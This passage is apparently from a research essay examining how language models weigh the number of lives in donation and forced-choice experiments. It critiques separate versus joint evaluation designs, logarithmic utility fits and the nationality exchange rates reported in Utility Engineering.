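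The pooled averages could also hide opposite preferences that cancel out. The comparison rules out an average difference of more than about 10 cents if all the answers are independent. If only a quarter of them are, that margin doubles to 20 cents, as large as the penalty for groups without details.

### What to vary instead

A better experiment would vary how much each dollar achieves. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) adapt a method from surveys used to value public goods. They ask models about policies that improve water quality by different amounts and at different costs, from the same starting condition. For hunger, the prompt could keep the number of children in need at 100,000 and state that each dollar provides one, ten or a hundred meals. A donor who cares about the children should give at least as much when a dollar provides more meals.

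Alexander and Kling also have the model act as an adviser to a household. A person who would give less to help more people may just have trouble with the numbers, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

Three versions of a programme would be enough to separate the effects that Experiment 7 confounds, all with unnamed children and the same total cost. The first would save 10 of 100 children at risk, the second 10 of 1,000, and the third 100 of 1,000, so there would be no doubt about how many children the money saves. Valuing the second less than the first would be psychophysical numbing, and valuing the third no more than the second would be scope insensitivity.

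The question should also ask how much helping the victims is worth rather than how much to donate. In four studies with 2,045 people, *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) found no evidence that people would donate more to larger groups, even after questions designed to draw attention to the numbers. A fifth study of 537 people used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks what a benefit is worth, and the answers rose with the number helped. The fifth study may also have differed in topic and participants, but the contrast gives reason not to treat a donation as a measure of how much the donor values the lives at stake.

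Raising the budget would make donations more informative. Suppose a model manages $500,000 for a relief agency, aid costs $264 per person, and any money left over goes to an equally good programme elsewhere. The model should give $264 for one person in need, $26,400 for a hundred, and $264,000 for a thousand. The budget covers about 1,900 people, so in any larger crisis the model should give the full $500,000. A model that spends $5,000 on one child would waste most of it. A model that spends less on 100,000 people than on 1,000 would be making an error that a small budget or an unstated price couldn't explain.

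## Judging cases one at a time and side by side

In Raiyan's Experiment 7, the models gave less as the number of hungry children rose from a single child to three million. Each prompt mentioned only one number, so no model could compare 1,000 children with 100,000 before choosing a gift. This method is called separate evaluation, and people who judge cases this way often have different preferences from people who see the same cases side by side. A flat or falling response to separate prompts may mean only that the number was hard to judge without a comparison.

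### Why a number is hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but when each student saw only one, offers tended to be higher for the smaller, undamaged one. A torn cover is easy to recognise as a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. According to the evaluability hypothesis, features that are hard to judge without a reference point have less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation.

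A reference point can also come from background information. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) had 294 students rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam and knew that higher scores were better. The table shows the average ratings.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
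|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

With no reference point, the best possible score received only 0.7 points more than the worst, which was not a statistically significant difference. When students knew the average, their responses jumped between 1,200 and 1,300 but changed little below or above that interval. When they knew the range, their responses rose by more than five points. The students with no reference point had as much reason to care about the score as those who knew the range, so a flat response doesn't show that a person is indifferent to a quantity.

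Separate evaluation can even make people fail a scope test. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set valued 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together.

Researchers can easily overlook this problem because they see every version of their own prompt. Someone who types 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 into a template is in joint evaluation, but each prompt gives the model only one of these numbers. *General Evaluability Theory*, a later extension of the hypothesis, also covers this kind of error, in which people mispredict how strongly others will react to differences in a value.

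### One child and eight children, compared directly

The number of victims may well be hard to judge when a case is seen alone. In one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with the expensive drug, each of 153 students had just earned 20 shekels and could give some of it towards the cost. Those who read about one identified child gave an average of 10.7 shekels, and those who read about eight identified children gave 5.0. Each student saw only one case and had no reason to think about how many children the same sum might otherwise save.

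Kogut and Ritov then presented the child and the group together. When people had to choose which to support, the preference reversed and the group received more. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes the result in more detail. When people could give to both, the two appeals received equal amounts, so comparison removed the single child's advantage but did not reverse it. The group received more only when people had to pick one.

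Erlandsson separates three tasks that researchers often group together as joint evaluation: rating each project, dividing a budget between projects, and choosing one. Rating and dividing allow a tie, but choosing does not, so someone who thinks two projects are equally good may still use size as a tie-breaker and pick the larger one. Erlandsson also cites an experiment on polar bears in which people would give no more to save 200 bears than 100 in separate evaluation, but almost twice as much in joint evaluation.

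In these human studies, people responded to a child's name and story even when they saw the case alone, but they needed a comparison to respond to the size of a group. If models behave like people, they should give the larger group more weight when they see the cases side by side.

### Fresh prompts and shared chats

A prompt sent as a fresh conversation is a separate evaluation because the model's input contains only one case. The model may still have reference points from training, such as the size of past famines, but the prompt doesn't include the other numbers the researcher is using.

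When a model answers several questions in one chat, only its first answer is a separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as ends of a continuum, and note that a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. A model doesn't need to remember them, because the text it processes for each new answer includes the earlier questions and its own answers. An experimenter who asks about ten children, then 100, then 1,000 in the same conversation is running something close to a joint evaluation, even if each question appears on its own.

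An informal test of gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023 gave an early example of the difference. The model was asked what share of revenue a company might reasonably spend on solving a problem that made some percentage of its staff lose the equivalent of one working day a week. When each percentage was given in a separate chat, the recommended share rose at first, then stayed the same once the problem affected more than 25% of staff. When all the questions were in one chat, starting with the smallest percentage, the recommended share kept rising.

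The flat part is harder to defend than a flat donation to famine relief. If a quarter of the staff lose one day in five, the company loses 5% of its working time, compared with 20% if all of them do, so a complete solution is worth four times as much. The model also gave nearly the same advice when the affected employees could not work at all. Still, the question didn't include the cost of a solution, and a company might pay the same for new software whether it helped a quarter of the staff or everyone.

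This was a quick test of one model, which newer models have long since surpassed. The separate questions were asked through a spreadsheet plugin and the shared chat took place in a browser, so other settings may have differed. In the shared chat, the quantities always increased from one question to the next, which encourages a higher answer each time.

### Rokia and a general fund

Raiyan's Experiment 4 tested joint evaluation on the 16 newer models and collected 3,903 answers. Each prompt contained a named child's appeal, the famine statistics, or both. The average gift was $2.94 for the named child, $2.78 for the statistics, and $2.85 when the prompt contained both. Raiyan reports that the named victim's advantage fell from d = 0.14 in separate evaluation to d = 0.07 in joint evaluation, and lists side-by-side comparison among the methods that reliably reduce the effect.

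The two values of d compare different things. The first compares gifts to the named child ($2.94) with gifts to the statistical victims ($2.78). The second measures how much gifts fall when statistics are added to the child's story (from $2.94 to $2.85), not how a model chooses between the two causes.

This second measure can't show whether joint evaluation weakens the preference. The combined average fell between the other two, so its distance from $2.94 had to be less than the original 16 cents. If the models had ignored the statistics and given $2.94 to the combined appeal too, d would have been zero. By Raiyan's method, joint evaluation would then have eliminated the preference for the named child, even though her story alone had determined the gift.

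The reduction could also be due to chance. It comes from a seven-cent difference, between $2.85 and $2.78, which is about 1.6 standard errors if the answers were independent and split evenly among the three versions. The gap in separate evaluation varied by more than that with temperature, from 33 cents at temperature 0 to 10 cents at 0.7.

The combined condition also included a budget task, in which the models divided $5 between Rokia "specifically", a general fund for the millions affected by the food crisis, and themselves. On average they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. This task directly measures how the models weighed Rokia against the fund, because money given to her could not go to the fund. Rokia received 66% of the money given away. In separate evaluation, the average gift to the named child was 51% of the sum of the two average gifts.

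Both results can therefore be true. Adding statistics to a child's story barely changed the total gift, and most models favoured the child when they had to divide money between the child and the millions. The dollar gaps, 16 cents in separate evaluation and $1.19 in the split, are not directly comparable, because in separate evaluation each appeal could receive up to $5 without taking anything from the other. Still, the evaluability hypothesis predicts that comparison would help the larger group, and the split gives no sign that it did. Nor does the split support Raiyan's advice that organisations use joint evaluation to reduce the bias.

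What the $2.85 represents is not entirely clear. In the methods section, the main measure in joint evaluation is the amount given to the identified victim, but that amount was $2.47, and the total given to Rokia and the fund was $3.75. The models may have answered the ordinary donation question after reading both appeals, although the published prompt for the combined condition includes only the question about the split. The three parts of the split also add up to $5.06. Raiyan attributes this to rounding, but rounding three averages to the nearest cent can change their sum by at most 1.5 cents, so some answers probably broke the rule that the amounts must total $5. The six-cent discrepancy is too small to affect the two-to-one preference for Rokia.

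The wording of the split is a bigger concern. Rokia comes first in both the question and the answer format, and "a general fund" is vaguer than a particular girl. A fairer version would swap the order in half the prompts and describe the same help for both causes. Even then, a split favouring Rokia would be evidence of a preference, and by the best-use standard that preference would be a mistake only if a dollar did more good through the fund.

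### How winning 20p or £12 would feel

A more thorough comparison of the two modes concerns money, not lives. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. The scale ran from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They studied nine chat models and one base model and used three conditions:

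- In single evaluation, each amount had its own prompt.
- In the memory condition, the model rated one amount at a time with its earlier answers in view.
- In joint evaluation, all 40 wins and losses appeared in one numbered list.

The study tested all nine chat models in single evaluation, but only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano in all three conditions. Each model completed each of its conditions 30 times.

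Marks and Vollberg fitted a power curve to the ratings,

rating = β × x^ρ,

where x is the amount in pounds and β is the rating for £1. Losses had their own curve with the sign reversed. An exponent ρ of 1 would make the ratings proportional to the amount, and 0 would make them flat.

In single evaluation, the exponents for the nine chat models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Since £12 is 60 times £0.20, the strength of feeling for the larger amount should be 60^ρ times that for the smaller:

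60^0.01 ≈ 1.04 and 60^0.37 ≈ 4.5.

Both extremes come from losses. GPT-4o-mini rated losing £12 as only about 4% worse than losing 20p, while Llama 4 Maverick rated it as about four and a half times as bad. GPT-4o-mini's exponent of 0.01 was the lowest the fitting procedure allowed, so its response to losses was practically flat. The base model's average exponent was about 0.07 in an earlier set of runs with slightly different prompts, which suggests this compression doesn't depend on chat training.

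The next table shows the exponents for wins in the two models that completed every condition, and the ratio of each fitted curve's value for a £12 win to its value for a 20p win.

| Condition | Kimi K2.5: ρ | £12 against 20p | GPT-5-nano: ρ | £12 against 20p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluation | 0.20 | 2.3 times | 0.16 | 1.9 times |
| Memory | 0.56 | 9.9 times | 0.34 | 4.0 times |
| Joint evaluation | 0.96 | 51 times | 0.98 | 55 times |

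When all the amounts were in one list, the ratings became almost proportional to the money. In a second study, about stock prices, the exponents also rose, from 0.26–0.43 in single evaluation to 0.98–0.99 in joint evaluation. Most models rated wins more strongly than equal losses in single evaluation, but this difference usually shrank or disappeared when comparisons were available.

Much of the compression in single evaluation may come from the answer scale. If ratings were proportional to the amount and £12 got the maximum of 50, 20p would get 0.83. But nothing in the 20p prompt indicates that £12 is the largest amount in the study, so a model has no reason to answer 0.83. GPT-4o-mini's fitted rating for a 20p win was about 46, which left only about 4 points for larger wins. The students had the same problem with the unfamiliar exam, but here a ceiling effect makes it worse.

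The human comparison has a similar weakness. Marks and Vollberg describe the models' compression as more extreme than the standard human exponent of about 0.88. With that exponent, £12 would count for 37 times as much as 20p. But the exponent comes from choices between gambles, in which people always have something to compare. A fairer comparison would use human ratings of single amounts, each from a different person.

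In the joint condition, the model wrote all its ratings in one list, so the format changed as well as the context. A list might encourage a model to spread out its ratings, even though the prompt told it to treat the trials as independent. The memory condition helps separate the two changes because the model still gave one rating at a time. The curves straightened there too, though less. The results come from only two models, so they show that context can have a large effect but not how common that effect is.

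None of this shows how models value lives. A person may reasonably get less happiness from each additional pound, but being saved matters as much to the tenth child as to the first. Nobody has yet run the same three conditions with numbers of people saved.

### Consistent answers and stable values

A model's joint answers may be consistent only because it can see its earlier answers, or the rest of the list, and makes each new answer fit. Their consistency is therefore not enough to show that the joint answers reflect the model's real values and the separate ones are noise.

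Suppose a user asks a model what it is worth to save ten children from an illness, and the model answers $1,000. It then answers $10,000 for 100 children. In a second chat, the user asks about 100 children first, and the model again answers $1,000, then $100 for ten. Within each chat, the answers are proportional to the number of children. But the model values saving ten children at $1,000 in the first chat and $100 in the second, so it has no stable value for a child.

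Marks and Vollberg's results show signs of this. In the memory condition, the curves became straighter on average, but curves from different runs of the same model varied more, ranging from nearly linear to almost flat after a sudden step. Each run presented the amounts in its own order, so an early rating may have set the pattern for the rest. If the earlier answers had only helped the model express a value it already had, the curves should have become more alike.

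The joint condition brought the runs closer together, onto a few shared slopes, but the ratings moved in opposite directions in the two models. By the fitted curves, Kimi K2.5 rated a £12 win at about 30 in single evaluation and 50 in the list, while GPT-5-nano's rating fell from about 40 to 18. A model can produce a straight line by copying the amounts or multiplying them all by the same number, without estimating how each win would feel. Marks and Vollberg checked for copied amounts and other faults, and only GPT-5-nano's joint condition had more than a negligible number of flagged answers. Removing those answers left the conclusions unchanged, but the check would not catch multiplied amounts, such as ratings of 8 for £5 and 16 for £10.

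The separate ratings don't look like stable values either. Kimi K2.5's ratings suggest that it values money in proportion to the amount raised to the power 0.20. If so, it would prefer a certain £2, worth 2^0.20 = 1.15, to an even chance of £12 or nothing, worth half of 12^0.20, or 0.82. Yet it was one of five models that took the gamble at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher average payoff. A choice presents both options together, so the model could compare each with the other. Marks and Vollberg also tried to predict choices from each run's ratings, but this didn't reliably work better than using the money amounts.

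Researchers could start each chat with a randomly chosen number of victims and check whether the answer for, say, 100 children depends on which number came first. This would help to separate a stable value from answers that merely agree with one another. The first answers from all the chats would also provide a separate evaluation, with no extra chats needed. This was not possible in the 2023 test of gpt-3.5-turbo because its shared chat always began with the smallest problem.

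Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either separate or joint evaluation is reliable. Separate evaluation can hide an important feature, but a list in which only the number of victims changes makes it obvious what the experimenter is studying. A good result in one mode doesn't guarantee a good result in the other, so the better choice for a test depends partly on how people will use the model. Software that sends a model one grant application at a time relies on separate evaluation, while a donor who asks a chatbot to compare two charities relies on joint evaluation.

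### Do models store numbers on a compressed scale?

The ratings may also be compressed because of how models represent numbers internally. Psychologists have found that young children space numbers on a line roughly logarithmically, with 10 about as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar compression inside language models.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examined this in small models, mainly versions of Llama and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. A model turns each number into a long list of internal values, and Cacioli measured how far apart these lists were for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the Llama layers where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers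 themselves explained 14% to 32%. The pattern also held for lengths of time and distances in space.

Language models may compress large numbers because of their training text. In a count of six million whole numbers from web pages, small numbers were far more common than large ones, and a model can represent such text efficiently by spacing small numbers further apart. Other researchers have found linear representations, or separate circular codes for each digit. Cacioli argues that the linear findings are compatible with compression because a logarithmic curve can look straight over short ranges. Cacioli also argues that the digit patterns are real but account for less of the variation.

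A model may represent quantities on a compressed scale without its answers showing the same compression. When Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, Llama needed a difference of about 20%, much as people do, but Mistral didn't. Both models performed at chance on times and distances, even though they also represented those logarithmically. Altering the internal signal for size affected comparisons mainly in the early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest. In the later layers, where the pattern was strongest, this had little more effect than a random alteration.

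The ratings of money also count against a simple link between a model's internal representation of numbers and its ratings. Kimi K2.5's exponent for wins rose from 0.20 to 0.96 when the amounts appeared in one list, with no change to the trained network. If a fixed compression of numbers caused the low exponent, it should have affected the list as well, unless comparison lets the model use the exact digits instead of a rough sense of size. Nobody has tested this directly by measuring the internal representations and the ratings in the same model. A logarithmic scale could also explain only why values rise slowly, and not why gifts in Raiyan's Experiment 7 fell as the number of children grew, because a logarithm rises with its input.

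## Choosing between outcomes that save different numbers of lives

A model given one appeal at a time may have no reference point for the number of victims, but a model choosing between two outcomes can compare their numbers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from terminal illness in one country or some number in another. They used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The estimated value often rose with the logarithm of the number of people, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount.

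The paper is better known for its exchange rates between groups of people. It estimates that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The curve and the exchange rates come from the same calculation, and critics dispute whether either shows what a model values.

### From forced choices to utilities

Each prompt describes two outcomes, and the model must answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. The model answers ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with them reversed, at temperature 1. The share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome is the estimated probability that the model prefers it.

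Each choice must be presented in both orders because models often favour one answer letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging the two orders gives each option a probability of 50%, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted other choices better. The interpretation is reasonable, though 50% could equally mean that the model judged the options to be equal or that it couldn't decide between them.

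The next step uses a Thurstonian model, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces to the "law of comparative judgment" that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of one fixed utility. On each choice, the language model behaves as if it drew one value from each outcome's curve and picked the higher. The probability that it prefers x to y is then

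P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a model must choose between saving 100 people in one country and 150 in another. It picks the 150 in nine of ten answers when that option comes first and in seven of ten when it comes second, or 80% overall. Φ(z) equals 0.80 when z is 0.84. If σ is 0.5 for both outcomes, the square root of the summed variances is 0.71, so the gap between the two means is 0.84 × 0.71, or 0.60.

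A program adjusts every μ and σ together until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. The main experiments covered 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models compared only about 9,000 of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs, because the program concentrated on pairs whose utilities looked close. On pairs left out of the fit, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50% for random guessing, so a single ranking explains most of its answers to this kind of question.

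For the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues took the means for different numbers of people in one group and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

The slope a is how quickly utility rises with the number saved, and b is the utility of saving one person. Each group has its own a and b. The analysis excludes any group for which the mean squared error of this fit was above 0.05.

The paper describes the fit as often very good, but its published example doesn't concern numbers of lives. It shows GPT-4o's utilities for giving named people and AI systems between about a tenth of a year and ten years of healthy life. Over such a short range, utilities that followed other curves would also pass the test. If utility rose with N^0.3, which doubles with each tenfold increase in N, and gained four units in all (the full height of the published plot), a logarithmic curve would still fit with a mean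 squared error of about 0.04, so the group would stay in the analysis.

### If the curve measured value

On the logarithmic curve in the earlier table of shapes, going from 1 life saved to 10 adds a ln(10), and so does going from 100 to 1,000. Nine more lives in the first case count as much as 900 more in the second.

The curve also has consequences for risk. An agent that maximises expected utility judges a gamble by averaging the utilities of its possible results. For an even chance of saving 10 people or 1,000, that average is

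½ [a ln(10) + b] + ½ [a ln(1,000) + b] = a ln(100) + b,

which is the utility of saving 100 people for certain. The gamble saves 505 people on average, so the agent would give up 405 expected lives to avoid the risk. It would likewise treat saving 1,000 people for certain as equal to an even chance of saving one person or a million.

The formula breaks down when a rescue might fail completely. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that followed the curve to zero would rather save one person for certain than take a 99.99% chance of saving a million. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), which derived people's values from gambles, reports that some respondents did show "infinite risk aversion" when society-wide gambles involved death. But a curve that researchers fitted only to positive numbers doesn't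 show that a language model has this preference.

### How hesitation can produce the same curve

Choices between outcomes that are certain reveal less about value than the formula suggests. A language model that always prefers saving more people ranks the outcomes the same way whether it values N lives at N, √N or ln(N). Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences determine a utility function only "up to monotonic transformations", so any rescaling that keeps the order is equally valid. The Thurstonian model estimates the distance between two outcomes from how often the language model picks the lower-ranked one, placing them closer together the more often it does.

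A logarithmic curve could therefore arise in a model that values every life equally. Suppose its sense of each number is off by a random percentage, so that it treats N people as N × e^ε, where ε comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. It then picks whichever number seems larger. The probability that it picks N₁ over N₂ is

Φ( (ln N₁ − ln N₂) / (s√2) ).

This is the Thurstonian formula with μ = ln(N) and σ = s. The fit would be perfectly logarithmic even though the model valued lives in exact proportion to their number. On this reading, the curve measures how reliably the model tells two quantities apart, which depends on their ratio, so the model would distinguish 100 from 200 as well as 1,000 from 2,000.

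Letting σ vary between outcomes doesn't solve the problem. If μ = ln(N) and σ = 0.33, the model chooses saving 200 people over saving 100 in 93% of answers. The figure is the same if value and noise are both proportional to the number of people, with μ = N and σ = 0.3N. For 1,000 people against 100, both versions predict that the model chooses the larger number in more than 99% of answers. Twenty answers per pair would not be enough to distinguish the two versions.

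GPT-4o seems unlikely to mistake 100 for 200, so its hesitation more probably comes from weighing a number against something else, such as a different nationality or a sum of money. GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000 but not between the car and $1,000 or $10,000, so it probably treats a range of amounts as roughly equal to the car. If such ranges widen in proportion to the numbers, the fitted curve will be logarithmic.

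Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, has correctly pointed out that the procedure doesn't force the utilities onto a logarithmic curve, and he finds the good fit interesting for that reason. But a model whose choices depend on the ratio between the numbers of lives would produce this curve whatever it valued, so the good fit doesn't favour the explanation that the curve reflects the model's values. Both explanations could be partly true.

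### A test with gambles

A researcher could use gambles over lives to distinguish between the two readings. The model would be given a choice between a gamble with equal chances of saving 10 people or 1,000 and an option that saves a fixed number for certain. The researcher would then raise the fixed number until the model switched to the certain option.

| Value of saving N lives | Certain rescue worth as much as the gamble |
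|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 people |
| Square root | about 300 people |
| Proportional | 505 people |

If the certain option saves 200 people, a model that values lives logarithmically should choose it, and one that values them proportionally should usually take the gamble. Random variation in a model's choices would make the point at which it switches to the certain option less sharp, but shouldn't move that point from 505 people to 100. The prompt would have to state that everyone not saved will die, and the numbers should vary so that the model can't rely on a familiar textbook problem.

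A model could still prefer certainty because it is averse to risk. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), most of Anthropic's models were relatively tolerant of risk on a questionnaire but relatively averse to it in lotteries for large sums of money. Claude Opus 5 chose a certain payment on the grounds that expected value "isn't the whole story for a one-shot decision". Telling the model that the same choice will arise in hundreds of separate outbreaks would make that reason much weaker. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) adds the precaution of checking that a fitted utility curve accurately predicts a model's choices before using it to infer the model's attitude to risk.

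*Utility Engineering* estimated a utility for each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities measure more than hesitation, since utilities that measured only hesitation would have no particular reason to predict choices between gambles.

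But the paper's example of a lottery with stated odds is an even chance of $100 or nothing. The paper reports no separate result for numbers of lives saved. It finds that errors shrink as models improve, but not how large they would be for a gamble between 10 lives and 1,000, so the lottery results don't supply the test. The money experiments by Marks and Vollberg give another reason to run it, because Kimi K2.5's compressed ratings of single wins implied that it would be cautious, but it didn't show that caution when it chose between gambles.

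### How a flat curve raises exchange rates

An exchange rate is the number of people in one group whose rescue the model values as much as that of one person in another. Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, and saving one person gives a utility of b_J for Japan and b_US for the United States. Setting the two curves equal gives

American lives per Japanese life = exp( (b_J − b_US) / a ).

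The exponent contains the gap between the groups divided by the slope. The table keeps the gap at 1.15 and changes only the slope.

| Slope a | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 99 |

The first and last rows describe models with equally strong preferences between one Japanese person and one American. The last model responds less to numbers, so it takes far more Americans to offset its preference for the Japanese person. A rate of ten to one may therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from scope insensitivity. General randomness in the answers affects the rate less, because it shrinks the preference between nationalities and the response to numbers together.

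Small errors in the gap also produce large errors in the rate. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.2 would change a rate of 10 to about 7 or 15. If the two slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of lives. With the same gap and slopes of 0.5 for Japan and 0.6 for the United States, one Japanese life would equal 6.8 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives would equal only about 2,150 American lives, or 2.15 each.

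The rate doesn't depend on whether the curve measures value or hesitation, provided the model compared groups near its indifference point, where it picks each side half the time. Rescaling the utilities doesn't move this point. If no tested pair is near it, the rate relies on the fitted curve.

GPT-4o ranked American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives, though its answer to a direct question might be that it has no such preference. Mazeika and colleagues call these "morally concerning biases" and describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" lives at the estimated rates.

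The researcher Olli Järviniemi objected to that phrase. He argued that, without context, it suggests that GPT-4o would sacrifice nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person when advising on a military conflict, or would weight Japanese lives ten times as heavily when comparing charities. It might also suggest that GPT-4o would accept ten times the risk of fatal accidents for American employees if it ran a company. An experimenter could simulate each situation and vary the nationalities. Järviniemi thought the forced choices provided very little evidence about how GPT-4o would act in any of these situations, because someone who rejects the whole question may still pick a letter when told to.

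Mazeika replied that behavioural economists often use forced choices, and that the Thurstonian model represents indifference correctly. This answers the concern that models may pick letters arbitrarily, but not the concern about whether their choices reflect how they would act. He also argued that hypothetical values are worth studying, just as most people would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country, even without evidence that this person would harm anyone.

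In only one of the paper's tests, models answered open questions instead of choosing a letter. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the most capable models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities predict some free answers. However, the painting scenario was hypothetical, and choosing a favourite painting is very different from allocating medical care.

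### Good news or a choice between lives

Another critic re-ran the released code and argued that the models may have understood the question differently from the researchers. The prompt describes its options as observations about the world, and doesn't state that choosing one group means letting the other die. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, sometimes preferred receiving $30 to a dying person being saved. It explained that the money would benefit it directly, and gave no sign of thinking that its choice would let someone die. It seemed to be judging which piece of news would be more welcome. Mazeika reported that when he tried the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini nearly always chose to save the person, and that sums of money ranked near the bottom in the full experiment.

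The news reading matters more for comparisons between countries. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria also implies that someone there had it, which is unusual and may point to an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria implies much less, because malaria is common there. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing a Nigerian life more. A similar inference could also make a model less sensitive to the number of lives saved. If 1,000 people have survived a terminal illness, at least 1,000 people had it, so a higher number of survivors may also mean that more people fell ill.

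The critic then rewrote the prompt so that each option stated what happened to both groups. One option might save 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died, and the other would save the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians died. With this wording, GPT-4o's exchange rates were much closer to one.

| Exchange rate in GPT-4o | Original prompt | Prompt stating both fates |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
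| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The original prompt gave 6.2 in the re-run, compared with about 10 in the paper, so the first result roughly replicated. The critic concluded that a model's rankings may be fairly stable but the size of its exchange rates is not. The clearer prompt may have weakened the preference between groups or made the model respond more strongly to numbers. By the formula above, either would bring a rate closer to one, so we can't tell from the rates alone which happened.

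Mazeika agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. He said he meant the prompts to ask about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, so a prompt that specified both fates described different states and could properly give different utilities. He also argued that the terminal-illness questions already implied an exclusive choice, and that the malaria problem didn't apply to them because people die of terminal illness everywhere. His first reply weakens the paper's wording, because if utilities belong to whole states of the world, including whatever the news implies about disease, they are not simply the value of a life in each country. The NeurIPS version of the paper lists the missing baseline as a limitation, though Mazeika and colleagues report "little empirical distortion" from it.

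The paper's robustness checks don't settle the dispute. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels for the options and minor changes in phrasing. But a correlation can stay high even when exchange rates change a lot, because it mostly reflects whether the outcomes keep their order and relative spacing across the whole set. In none of these checks was the model told that the people it didn't choose would die.

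The result also changed when other researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option. It then consistently valued lives equally, whatever the nationality. The model may have been trained to avoid ranking people, a reluctance that a forced choice gets around, but equality may also be its best answer, which it can't give when forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested a related assumption, that surveys of models' cultural values reflect the model and not the survey's design. It concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

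### Reasoning, newer models and replications

In the same exchange, Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1". He compared the immediate answers to fast, intuitive human judgement and the reasoned ones to slower thought. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function. He said the result would appear in the paper, but the NeurIPS version doesn't include it. Without the figures, it's unclear how close to 1 the rates came, or whether reasoning also made the response to numbers steeper.

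If the result holds, the original rates matter less in practice, because a model allocating medical care would probably reason first. Some software may still use immediate answers to save time or money, and the original rates remain relevant there.

In October 2025, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Large differences remained, this time mostly by race, sex and immigration status. GPT-5 valued lives in most racial groups almost equally, but valued white lives only about a twentieth as much. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. In November, *New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs* (Arctotherium, 2025) extended the work to political affiliation, and in December Arctotherium (2025) added sexual orientation.

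The October results also show that these rates can depend on how a group is named. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable category in its set and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, though the two phrases largely describe the same people. A model that valued the people themselves should have given both phrases similar ranks. Haiku seems to have responded largely to the approval or hostility that each phrase carries in ordinary writing.

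The same model's estimated rate between undocumented immigrants and US immigration officers was roughly 7,000 to one. A rate that high requires a gap of about 4.4 units if the slope is 0.5, but less than 0.9 if the slope is 0.1. We therefore can't read the rate as a measure of hostility without knowing how strongly the model responded to numbers.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is a more formal replication that presented the options in both orders and typically collected about 9,100 choices for each model and type of outcome. It counted any unusable answer, which could include a refusal, as half a vote for each option. It also checked directly whether fitted utility rose with the number saved within each religion, animal species or country.

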